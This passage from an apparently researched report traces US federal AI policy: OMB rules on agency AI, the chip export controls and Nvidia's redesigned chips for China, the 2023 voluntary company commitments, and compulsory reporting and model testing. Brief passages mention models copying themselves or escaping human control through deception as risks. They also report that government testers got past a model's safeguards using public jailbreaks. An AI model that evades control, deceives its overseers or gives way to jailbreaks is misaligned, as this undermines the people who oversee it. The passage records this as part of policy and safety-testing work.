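6. **Tell people and let them appeal.** A veteran whose request the system had wrongly marked as fraudulent was entitled to notice, a contact and, where practicable, reconsideration by a person. The notice could wait if it would disrupt an investigation. The agency did not have to offer an opt-out, because Young exempted systems used only against fraud.

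Testing and appeals matter because a fraud detection system can flag many more honest requests than fraudulent ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are fraudulent, a system that catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest requests will produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Staff who held every flagged payment would withhold money from about 11 honest veterans for each fraudulent request they stopped.

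The first step is the weak point. If an employee looks at the score along with other evidence before holding a payment, the agency can argue that the score is not "a principal basis" for the decision. If the chief AI officer agrees, the remaining steps no longer apply.

### What agencies did

Agencies had started publishing inventories under an executive order from the end of Trump's first term, and Congress later required them by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found that only five were comprehensive. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

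By 16 December 2024, 37 agencies had reported 1,757 uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). They identified 227 of these as affecting rights or safety, including 145 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings later counted 351 such uses for 2024, about a sixth of the inventory, which had grown by then.

Many of these uses missed the deadline. OMB gave extensions to 206 rights- or safety-impacting uses, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a summary by the federal Chief Information Officers Council. If all 206 were among the original 227, about nine in ten needed more time. The council gave no total for waivers, although Young had required agencies to publish a summary of each one.

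Martorana's figures are more encouraging. She reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 per cent. Both sets of figures can be right, because a system that lacked even one required practice needed an extension or waiver. But fewer than half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out, the safeguard that matters most to someone who has just lost a benefit.

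The extensions also show the limits of OMB's threat to shut systems down. OMB officials considered whether a shutdown would interrupt critical services when deciding whether to grant an extension, so an agency had a stronger case for running a system without the full safeguards if it depended on that system more.

### Too much regulation

OMB had published a draft in November 2023, and it replied to the comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI. OMB cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act and its long-standing authority over federal information technology. The objection to making rules without a statute is weaker against M-24-10 than against the rest of the programme, because Congress had told OMB to issue guidance on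 agencies' use of AI, though it had not written the safeguards itself.

Other commenters objected to the burden. Some thought the definitions would cover harmless uses, and suppliers feared that documenting their training data would expose trade secrets. OMB adjusted the definitions, accepted descriptive summaries of suppliers' data where an agency could not get the data itself, and moved the deadline from August to December. It kept the questions about suppliers' data because flawed training data affects how a system performs. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and suppliers struggled to combine the growing body of AI guidance with ordinary purchasing rules, and were often unsure when in a purchase to carry out the risk assessments.

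The ideological objection came from Republicans, whose 2024 election platform accused Biden's order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They could point to M-24-10, which required chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" and agencies to reduce disparities that decreased equity as well as those that broke the law. The administration had argued in the order that careless use of AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Agencies can compare a system's error rates between groups as a test of accuracy, without taking a political position. But the critics had a case about lawful disparities, because deciding which of them are unfair requires a political judgement.

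### Too little protection

Commenters who wanted stronger protection thought chief AI officers had too much freedom to waive the rules. They proposed time limits, regular reviews or an end to waivers. OMB kept the waivers but required officers to certify each year that they were still valid and to publish the reasons. Commenters also wanted agencies' budgets to depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that.

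They also criticised the exemption for national security systems, warning that an agency might use a trivial security purpose to shield an AI system for policing or immigration. OMB replied that federal law limits what counts as a national security system and that Biden's order had reserved those systems for a separate memorandum. The intelligence agencies were also exempt from the minimum practices, and the Defense Department did not have to list its AI uses individually, so the public had the least information about some of the government's most intrusive work.

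Several commenters asked OMB to ban certain uses, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused, arguing that agencies already had to give up any AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. But the agency that wanted the system would make that judgment itself, even if its reviewers had not helped build the system.

The largest gap was outside the federal government. M-24-10 covered an agency that screened its own job applicants with AI, but not a private employer using the same software. Agencies did not have to attach the safeguards to federal grants either, so a state or city could spend federal money on a system that met none of them. The memo also gave the public no new legal rights. A person harmed by a private company's system had to rely on existing discrimination, credit and consumer law, and closing that gap would have required Congress to pass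 a law.

### What the 2025 memos kept

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the statutes behind M-24-10 remained. In April his budget director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025). The White House (2025) presented the change as a break with "unnecessary bureaucracy", but Vought kept the chief AI officers, annual inventories, testing before use, impact assessments, published waivers and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not comply. He also kept the exemption for national security systems.

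Vought merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. He exempted small, temporary pilot projects that an agency's chief AI officer had approved. The officers no longer had a duty to promote equity, although impact assessments still had to describe any data about legally protected groups. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18, and National Law Review noted the new policy's strong preference for American-made AI.

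Both of Young's definitions already contained the "principal basis" test, which Brookings treated as a Trump administration change. Vought more clearly changed who applied the test. Under Young, only the chief AI officer could remove a listed use from the safeguards, and had to report the decision to OMB. Vought let any "appropriate agency official" do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. Agencies still had to publish a summary of each decision, but the chief AI officer had to send it to OMB only on request.

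FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies took this route for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory, which they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

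Nevertheless, of the uses flagged under Biden that Brookings could match between the two years, 85 per cent kept a high-impact label after the change of government. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which helped FBI field offices sort threats. The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent.

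Compliance is harder to judge. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards, but an agency may have tested a system without publishing the details. Friedler acknowledged this possibility for Veterans Affairs, which had disclosed more the year before. As the April 2026 deadline arrived, several agencies added details to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from systems.

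## 2023: redesigned chips, allied controls and the revised thresholds

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if both its calculating speed and the speed of its connections to other chips reached set limits. Nvidia slowed the connections, and by spring 2023 it was lawfully offering Chinese customers close copies of its two best AI chips.

### The A800 and H800

The A800 replaced the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson confirmed that the new chip went into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. That was either before the public rule or within weeks of it, so Nvidia had probably designed the chip around the private letter it received in August, which covered the same two qualities as the rule.

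Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for server buyers, lists the A800 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, the same as the A100. According to the guide, the only difference is that the A800's NVLink connection between chips carries 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the question of whether Nvidia had left itself room to sell a 500-gigabyte version a year later.

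The H800, which followed in March 2023, exposed a larger flaw in the rules, which did not limit the performance of a chip whose connections were slow enough. It was a version of the H100, Nvidia's newest chip, with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and much slower 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. At 8 bits it still performed 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 15,832 against a limit of 4,800. Chinese companies could therefore buy a chip three times as fast as the A100, which was no longer available to them.

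Slower connections lengthen training, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. If a training step on A100s takes 100 milliseconds, including 15 spent waiting for data to cross NVLink, the wait on A800s grows by half, to 22.5 milliseconds, and the whole step takes 7.5 per cent longer. On the same assumptions, a step takes about 19 per cent longer on H800s than on H100s. Programmers can shorten the wait by having the chips calculate while data is moving. NVLink also mainly joins chips within a server, and traffic between servers uses separate network equipment, which Nvidia had no need to slow down.

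The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view in its revised chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which says the agency had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Chinese companies had acted on the same assessment. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia processors, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on H800s.

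### Japan and the Netherlands

The United States had imposed its 2022 equipment controls without its allies, but the two most important, Japan and the Netherlands, joined within a year. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan and the Netherlands then wrote their own rules, and neither country's rules named China.

Japan announced in March that it would control exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the rule took effect on 23 July. The list covered machines for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and testing. Exporters needed individual licences except for sales to 42 friendly countries and territories.

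In June the Dutch government published a shorter list, which took effect on 1 September. It covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and some deposition equipment. Until the end of the year, ASML could still ship machines it already had licences for, although the government partly revoked one of those licences shortly before it expired.

The allies controlled particular machines, but neither copied the American requirement for a licence to send any item, however basic, to an advanced Chinese factory, or the American restrictions on what citizens could do there. The Dutch list omitted two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which a skilled manufacturer can use to produce fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times.

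BIS closed much of that last gap by itself in October 2023. The United States normally claims jurisdiction over a foreign machine only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. BIS reduced that share to zero for these lithography machines when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands took over the licensing of both models in September 2024.

Chinese factories bought heavily during the delay before the allied controls arrived. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was largely filling old orders for factories making older kinds of chip, so not all of this was stockpiling.

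### Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without advance notice. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's main processor on a 7 nm process. The American rule was meant to stop Chinese factories from making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below.

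Republicans in Congress, including Michael McCaul, thought the policy had failed and called for an end to all technology exports to Huawei and SMIC. Raimondo told a House committee in September that the government had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale".

The dates suggest instead that the controls came too late. In July 2022, three months before the first chip rule, TechInsights had already found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. The weak 2020 listing had let SMIC buy much of the equipment it needed. The Dutch controls took effect three days after the phone went on sale, so the phone is not evidence of whether they worked.

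Stockpiling is also part of the explanation. The phone contained memory chips from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the earlier American restrictions and that it had opened an investigation. Huawei may have been using old stock or buying through intermediaries. A stockpile of chips cannot explain the processor, which SMIC had made recently, though SMIC may well have been using stockpiled spare parts.

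But the lateness of the controls does not fully excuse the policy. Gregory Allen of CSIS had expected SMIC's advanced production to slow and perhaps stop without American parts and engineers. Ten months after the rule, SMIC was supplying chips for a mass-market phone. Outsiders could not tell from the phone how many of SMIC's chips worked or what each one cost. Both matter more for AI processors because those chips are several times larger and a single defect can ruin one.

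### The new tests for chips

BIS released its revised rules on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test, which Nvidia had designed chips to get around, and based the new limits on two metrics.

Total processing performance (TPP) is essentially the 2022 score for calculating speed under a new name. It multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length. BIS rewrote the definition because companies had complained that the industry used "operations" inconsistently.

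Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. CSET reports that a Commerce official said in November that manufacturers should count the whole logic die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit), including the small memories built into it, but leave out separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

The second number, density, stops manufacturers from splitting one forbidden chip into several permitted ones. If 4,800 were the only limit, a company could sell three chips that score 1,700 each and together match an A100. Lowering that limit for every chip would also have covered old data-centre processors and ordinary games cards, because a large, outdated chip can score as much as a small modern one, though its density is lower. The tests for a data-centre chip going to China are as follows.

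| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| All other combinations | | None under this control |

In the notification band, the seller tells BIS about the planned export and waits 25 days while officials decide whether it can go ahead or needs a full licence. Sales to military users are not eligible. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

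Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall under the rule only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and then require notification instead of a full licence. This category included the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest games card. Nvidia soon released a slower version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP below 4,800.

### Three Nvidia chips under the new tests

Nvidia's specifications give the following results. As before, the figures leave out the gains from skipping zeros.

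| Chip | Operations per second | TPP | Logic area | Density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Licence |
| H800 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Licence |
| H20 | 296 trillion at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | No requirement |

The A800 and H800 both failed the TPP test and would also have failed the density test. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, whose TPP was 1.3 per cent below the notification threshold of 2,400. Its density was 9 per cent below the threshold of 3.2 that applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

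The H20 was close to the limit of what the rule allowed. To avoid both controls, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more must have a density below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic silicon. Lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a single-die chip can avoid both controls only if its TPP is under 2,400. To get close to that figure with a density below 3.2, it needs a die of nearly 750 square millimetres or more.

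Nvidia already had such a chip, the H20, which uses the same large die as the H100 with many of its calculating units switched off. The whole die counts towards the area, so switching units off lowers both the TPP and the density. This makes the computing power expensive, because the customer pays for a full-size die that does 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic. It would take almost seven H20s to match one H100 in training, even with perfect connections.

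The comparison looks very different for running a finished model. To write each new token, a model's weights must pass from memory into the processor, and for a single user this transfer usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 for the standard H100. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes:

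- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second at most
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens per second at most

The H20's advantage shrinks or reverses when a company serves many users at once, because the processor can read each weight once and use it for several users, so arithmetic limits speed again. The same happens when a model processes a long prompt. Still, the H20 was a good chip for running models, and none of the new tests measured memory. Nvidia could also give it the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink, because BIS had stopped using connection speed as a criterion.

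### More countries, and Chinese companies abroad

BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Some, such as Russia and Iran, were under American arms embargoes and faced the same presumption of denial as China. For the others BIS generally presumed approval, so the requirement mainly let officials see who was buying the chips.

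The second change followed the buyer instead of the destination. If a company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country, or its ultimate parent did, it needed a licence for the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. CSET describes this as the first time BIS had used a customer's headquarters to prevent evasion, and gives examples of how officials would probably treat an H100:

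- For a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, they would usually approve the licence.
- For an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, they would usually refuse.
- For a Tencent subsidiary in Germany, they would decide case by case.

Chips in the notification band were outside this test, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam could buy them without a licence or a notification. A Chinese company could still rent controlled chips from a foreign cloud provider. BIS asked for comments on how to address this and how a provider could tell whether a customer was training a large model.

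### A warning sign for foundries

The foreign direct product rule already barred a foundry such as TSMC from making a controlled chip for a Chinese customer without a licence. But foundries could not work out TPP from a design file, so they relied on what the customer told them. BIS gave them criteria they could check. A foundry now had to investigate before filling an order from a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country if the chip had high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion).

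A foundry could first estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, a die of about 556 square millimetres would reach 50 billion. This usually overestimates the count, so a chip whose estimate is below the limit needs no further check. For borderline cases, the foundry could count the transistors with its ordinary design-checking software.

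CSET thought this would make evasion by Chinese designers significantly harder. But the foundry needed to know who the customer was, and a customer could hide behind another company. Another gap was that when a processor consisted of several smaller dies, the foundry had to count only the ones it made itself. BIS also put two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, so foundries needed a licence to supply them with any chip.

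### Published limits and redesigned chips

Manufacturers can use a published limit to work out exactly how far they must reduce a product's capabilities. Nvidia redesigned its data-centre chips for China after the first rule and again after the second. BIS took a year to correct the first limits, during which Chinese companies could buy H800s, and they had a reason to buy early because they expected further updates. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles in the short term.

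The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 chip rule. When companies asked for longer, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key factory machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The government then cut the notice period short for Nvidia's main products, telling the company on 23 October that the licence requirement applied to them immediately.

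The argument for fixed limits is that exporters need to know what they may sell. A rule against "chips useful for training advanced AI" would be harder to design around, but only officials could say what it covered, and a company might spend years developing a product before finding out whether it could be exported. Some companies told BIS that even the 2022 numerical limits were so complicated that smaller exporters might break them by mistake or turn away lawful business. BIS promised to review the limits regularly, and its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

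The second set of limits worked much better than the first, judged by training performance. The H800 kept all of the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit speed, while the H20 kept less than a sixth of it. If a manufacturer redesigns a chip and the result is much weaker, the rule has achieved its purpose. The A800 and H800 show that BIS first limited the wrong thing, but they do not show that fixed limits cannot work.

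Leaving the limits unchanged also suited Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips had reached 23.6 times, and that later policy changes could cut it to 3.54 times.

BIS also asked for ideas that might avoid the trade-off. One was to let a group of up to 256 fast chips communicate freely while limiting their traffic with the outside to one gigabyte per second. Cryptographic keys in tamper-proof hardware would identify the chips in the group. Customers could then train small and medium models on the best chips but could not join thousands of them to train a large one. This would have controlled the size of the cluster directly, but BIS was asking whether anyone could build such a system, how long it would take and what it would cost.

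Leaving the H20 unrestricted is harder to defend. In December 2023 Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the chip still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day. Nvidia sold the H20 in China throughout 2024, and the Biden administration left office without restricting it. The Trump administration later stopped the sales and then allowed them again. Biden officials may have decided that the H20 was acceptable to sell because it was so weak at training. That was reasonable given their stated aim in 2023, which was to restrict the training of the most advanced models. But the military uses BIS had listed, such as target recognition and faster battlefield decisions, depend on running models as well as training them.

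## July 2023 to 2024: commitments, reporting and testing for the largest AI models

By 2023 the chip rules aimed to keep China from training the most advanced AI models, but no US law required a company training such a model to tell the government about it or test it for dangers. The Biden administration first asked the leading companies for voluntary commitments. It then used the Defense Production Act to require reports, and set up an institute that could test models before release if their developers agreed. Officials never gained the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

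### The companies' promises

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the announcement, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. test major new models for dangers by "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, with help from outside experts
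2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish each important model's abilities, limits and safety test results
7. research social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
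8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand the technology.

The first promise was the most specific. Testers were to check whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could control physical equipment or copy itself. They were also to check for bias.

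Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having committed to publish a safety report on it. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it could apply to new models from companies that were behind the leaders. The revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also acknowledged that a company's responsibilities depend on its role in developing AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

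The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments an "important bridge to government action". In the meantime, nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

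### Did the companies keep them?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, thought a year on that most of the companies had technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he noted that OpenAI's reward scheme for finding flaws excluded problems with its models. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which might be a precursor to self-copying.

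The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers independently. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

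The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple scored 13. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45.

The scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no sound or image models and so met that commitment automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

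A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models, and a company that describes its security in detail may help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have said more. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that already tested its models would score well without changing anything.

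Some of the promises were too vague to check. Companies committed "generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping them. This vagueness helps explain why Stein-Perlman found most companies technically compliant while the later study gave them barely half the available points.

### Section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order

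Biden made some of this disclosure compulsory in section 4.2 of his October 2023 executive order. He gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". According to the text published by the White House, this meant a model with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

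- helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks
- escaping human control through deception.

A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, since a thief or a determined user might remove them.

Developers had to disclose their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and any steps they had taken to reduce the dangers. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, they had to include the results of any tests they had already run relating to biological weapons, software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not itself require companies to run these tests.

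Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In the same section, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to run checks on their customers.

Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order based its reporting requirements on amounts of computing until Commerce set its own technical conditions.

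| Subject of the report | Threshold | Rough equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | 50,000 chips for two months |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training | 100 chips for a month |
| Clusters in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 chips at 8 bits, or 101,000 at 16 bits |

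Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government but not to get its approval. A company could start training before officials read its report, and it could release a model even if the test results were alarming. The order set no safety standard that a model had to meet.

### Reaching 10²⁶ operations

At 16 bits, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, not counting the gains from skipping zeros. Allowing for time spent waiting for data, a well-run training job might use 40 per cent of that speed. For 50,000 chips:

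50,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 = about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = about 5 million seconds, or 58 days

Training at 8 bits could halve the time. The company would still have to report the model, but not the cluster, because 50,000 H100s have a theoretical maximum of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8 bits, 1 per cent under the separate limit for clusters.

Few companies could train on this scale when Biden signed the order. Even in September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

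Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the model most likely to have crossed the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training took several times that many operations. Musk said in early January that the main stage of training was complete, but xAI did not release the model until February.

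The biological threshold had an effect sooner. In June 2024 the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times that threshold.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Raimondo announced the plan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

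In September BIS proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register. A company would email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or building a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this every quarter for seven more quarters.

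BIS kept the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and planned a separate survey for biological ones. It raised the minimum link speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its machines over several buildings. BIS clarified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, because a company could otherwise have halved its total by counting the pair as one.

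The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, but BIS could add others. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considered this an extremely broad power to gather information (Bullock 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). Companies that refused to answer would face civil and possibly criminal penalties.

Two of the companies most affected accepted the principle of reporting but asked for changes. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year, have more time to answer, and have its replies handled securely. OpenAI asked BIS to use standard questions relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon unless the next administration dropped it. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, and regular reporting never began.

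### The AI Safety Institute

The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. Its staff could test models directly, whereas BIS collected companies' own test results. The institute was not a regulator, however, and needed a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments belonged to the institute's consortium, a forum for discussing standards, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share such information.

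The institute and its British counterpart first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get around its safeguards. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and in most cases obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 in the same three areas. It performed about as well as earlier models in hacking exercises, but it also solved some cryptography problems that none of them had solved.

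The institutes tested both models before release and published their findings afterwards. Anthropic released the tested version of Claude in October 2024, and the findings followed in November. For o1, the release and then the findings came in December. Early access gave the companies a chance to fix problems, but they still decided whether to release the models. The jailbreak result supports the order's approach of judging a model by what it could do without its safeguards.

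### The Defense Production Act

Biden required the reports under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. That section lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

Several prominent Republicans argued that this was unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called it an abuse of emergency powers and asked BIS to withdraw its proposal. Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, made the argument most fully (Mehra 2025, in *Executive Orders on AI*). She argued that the president may gather information only to carry out the purposes of the Act, which are mainly to secure supplies of goods needed for national defence.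 Earlier presidents had used the Act to speed up weapons production, build an oil pipeline and obtain ventilators in the pandemic. AI, she argued, was not in short supply, and the dangers Biden described were mostly in the future. She thought courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a rule of great economic or political significance.

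Bullock replied that Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas in 2000–01. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, had already examined using it for AI in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published in 2021. He thought the authority in section 705 was strong, but predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government used it on AI companies.

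BIS's own defence rationale, published in the Federal Register, was that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI and would want to build the most capable models into their products. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, how reliable the models were and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

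Bullock's argument about the text was stronger. Mehra's case relies partly on passages elsewhere in the order about discrimination, job losses and labelling AI content, while the questions in section 4.2 concern weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models. Mehra also thought courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign enemies, which is close to what BIS proposed. But the objection was stronger against the quarterly reports than against the January survey. As Bullock acknowledged, the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry, and BIS wanted to collect information indefinitely. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

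### Large companies and start-ups

Critics also warned that the rules would hold back competition. Mehra expected disclosure to require specialist staff and delay products, and compared the policy to tying one's shoelaces together before a race with China. More generally, she feared that AI regulators would come to depend on the leading companies for expertise, and that those companies would use their influence to obtain rules too costly for start-ups. Thomas Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation predicted "unnecessary red tape" and a risk to trade secrets.

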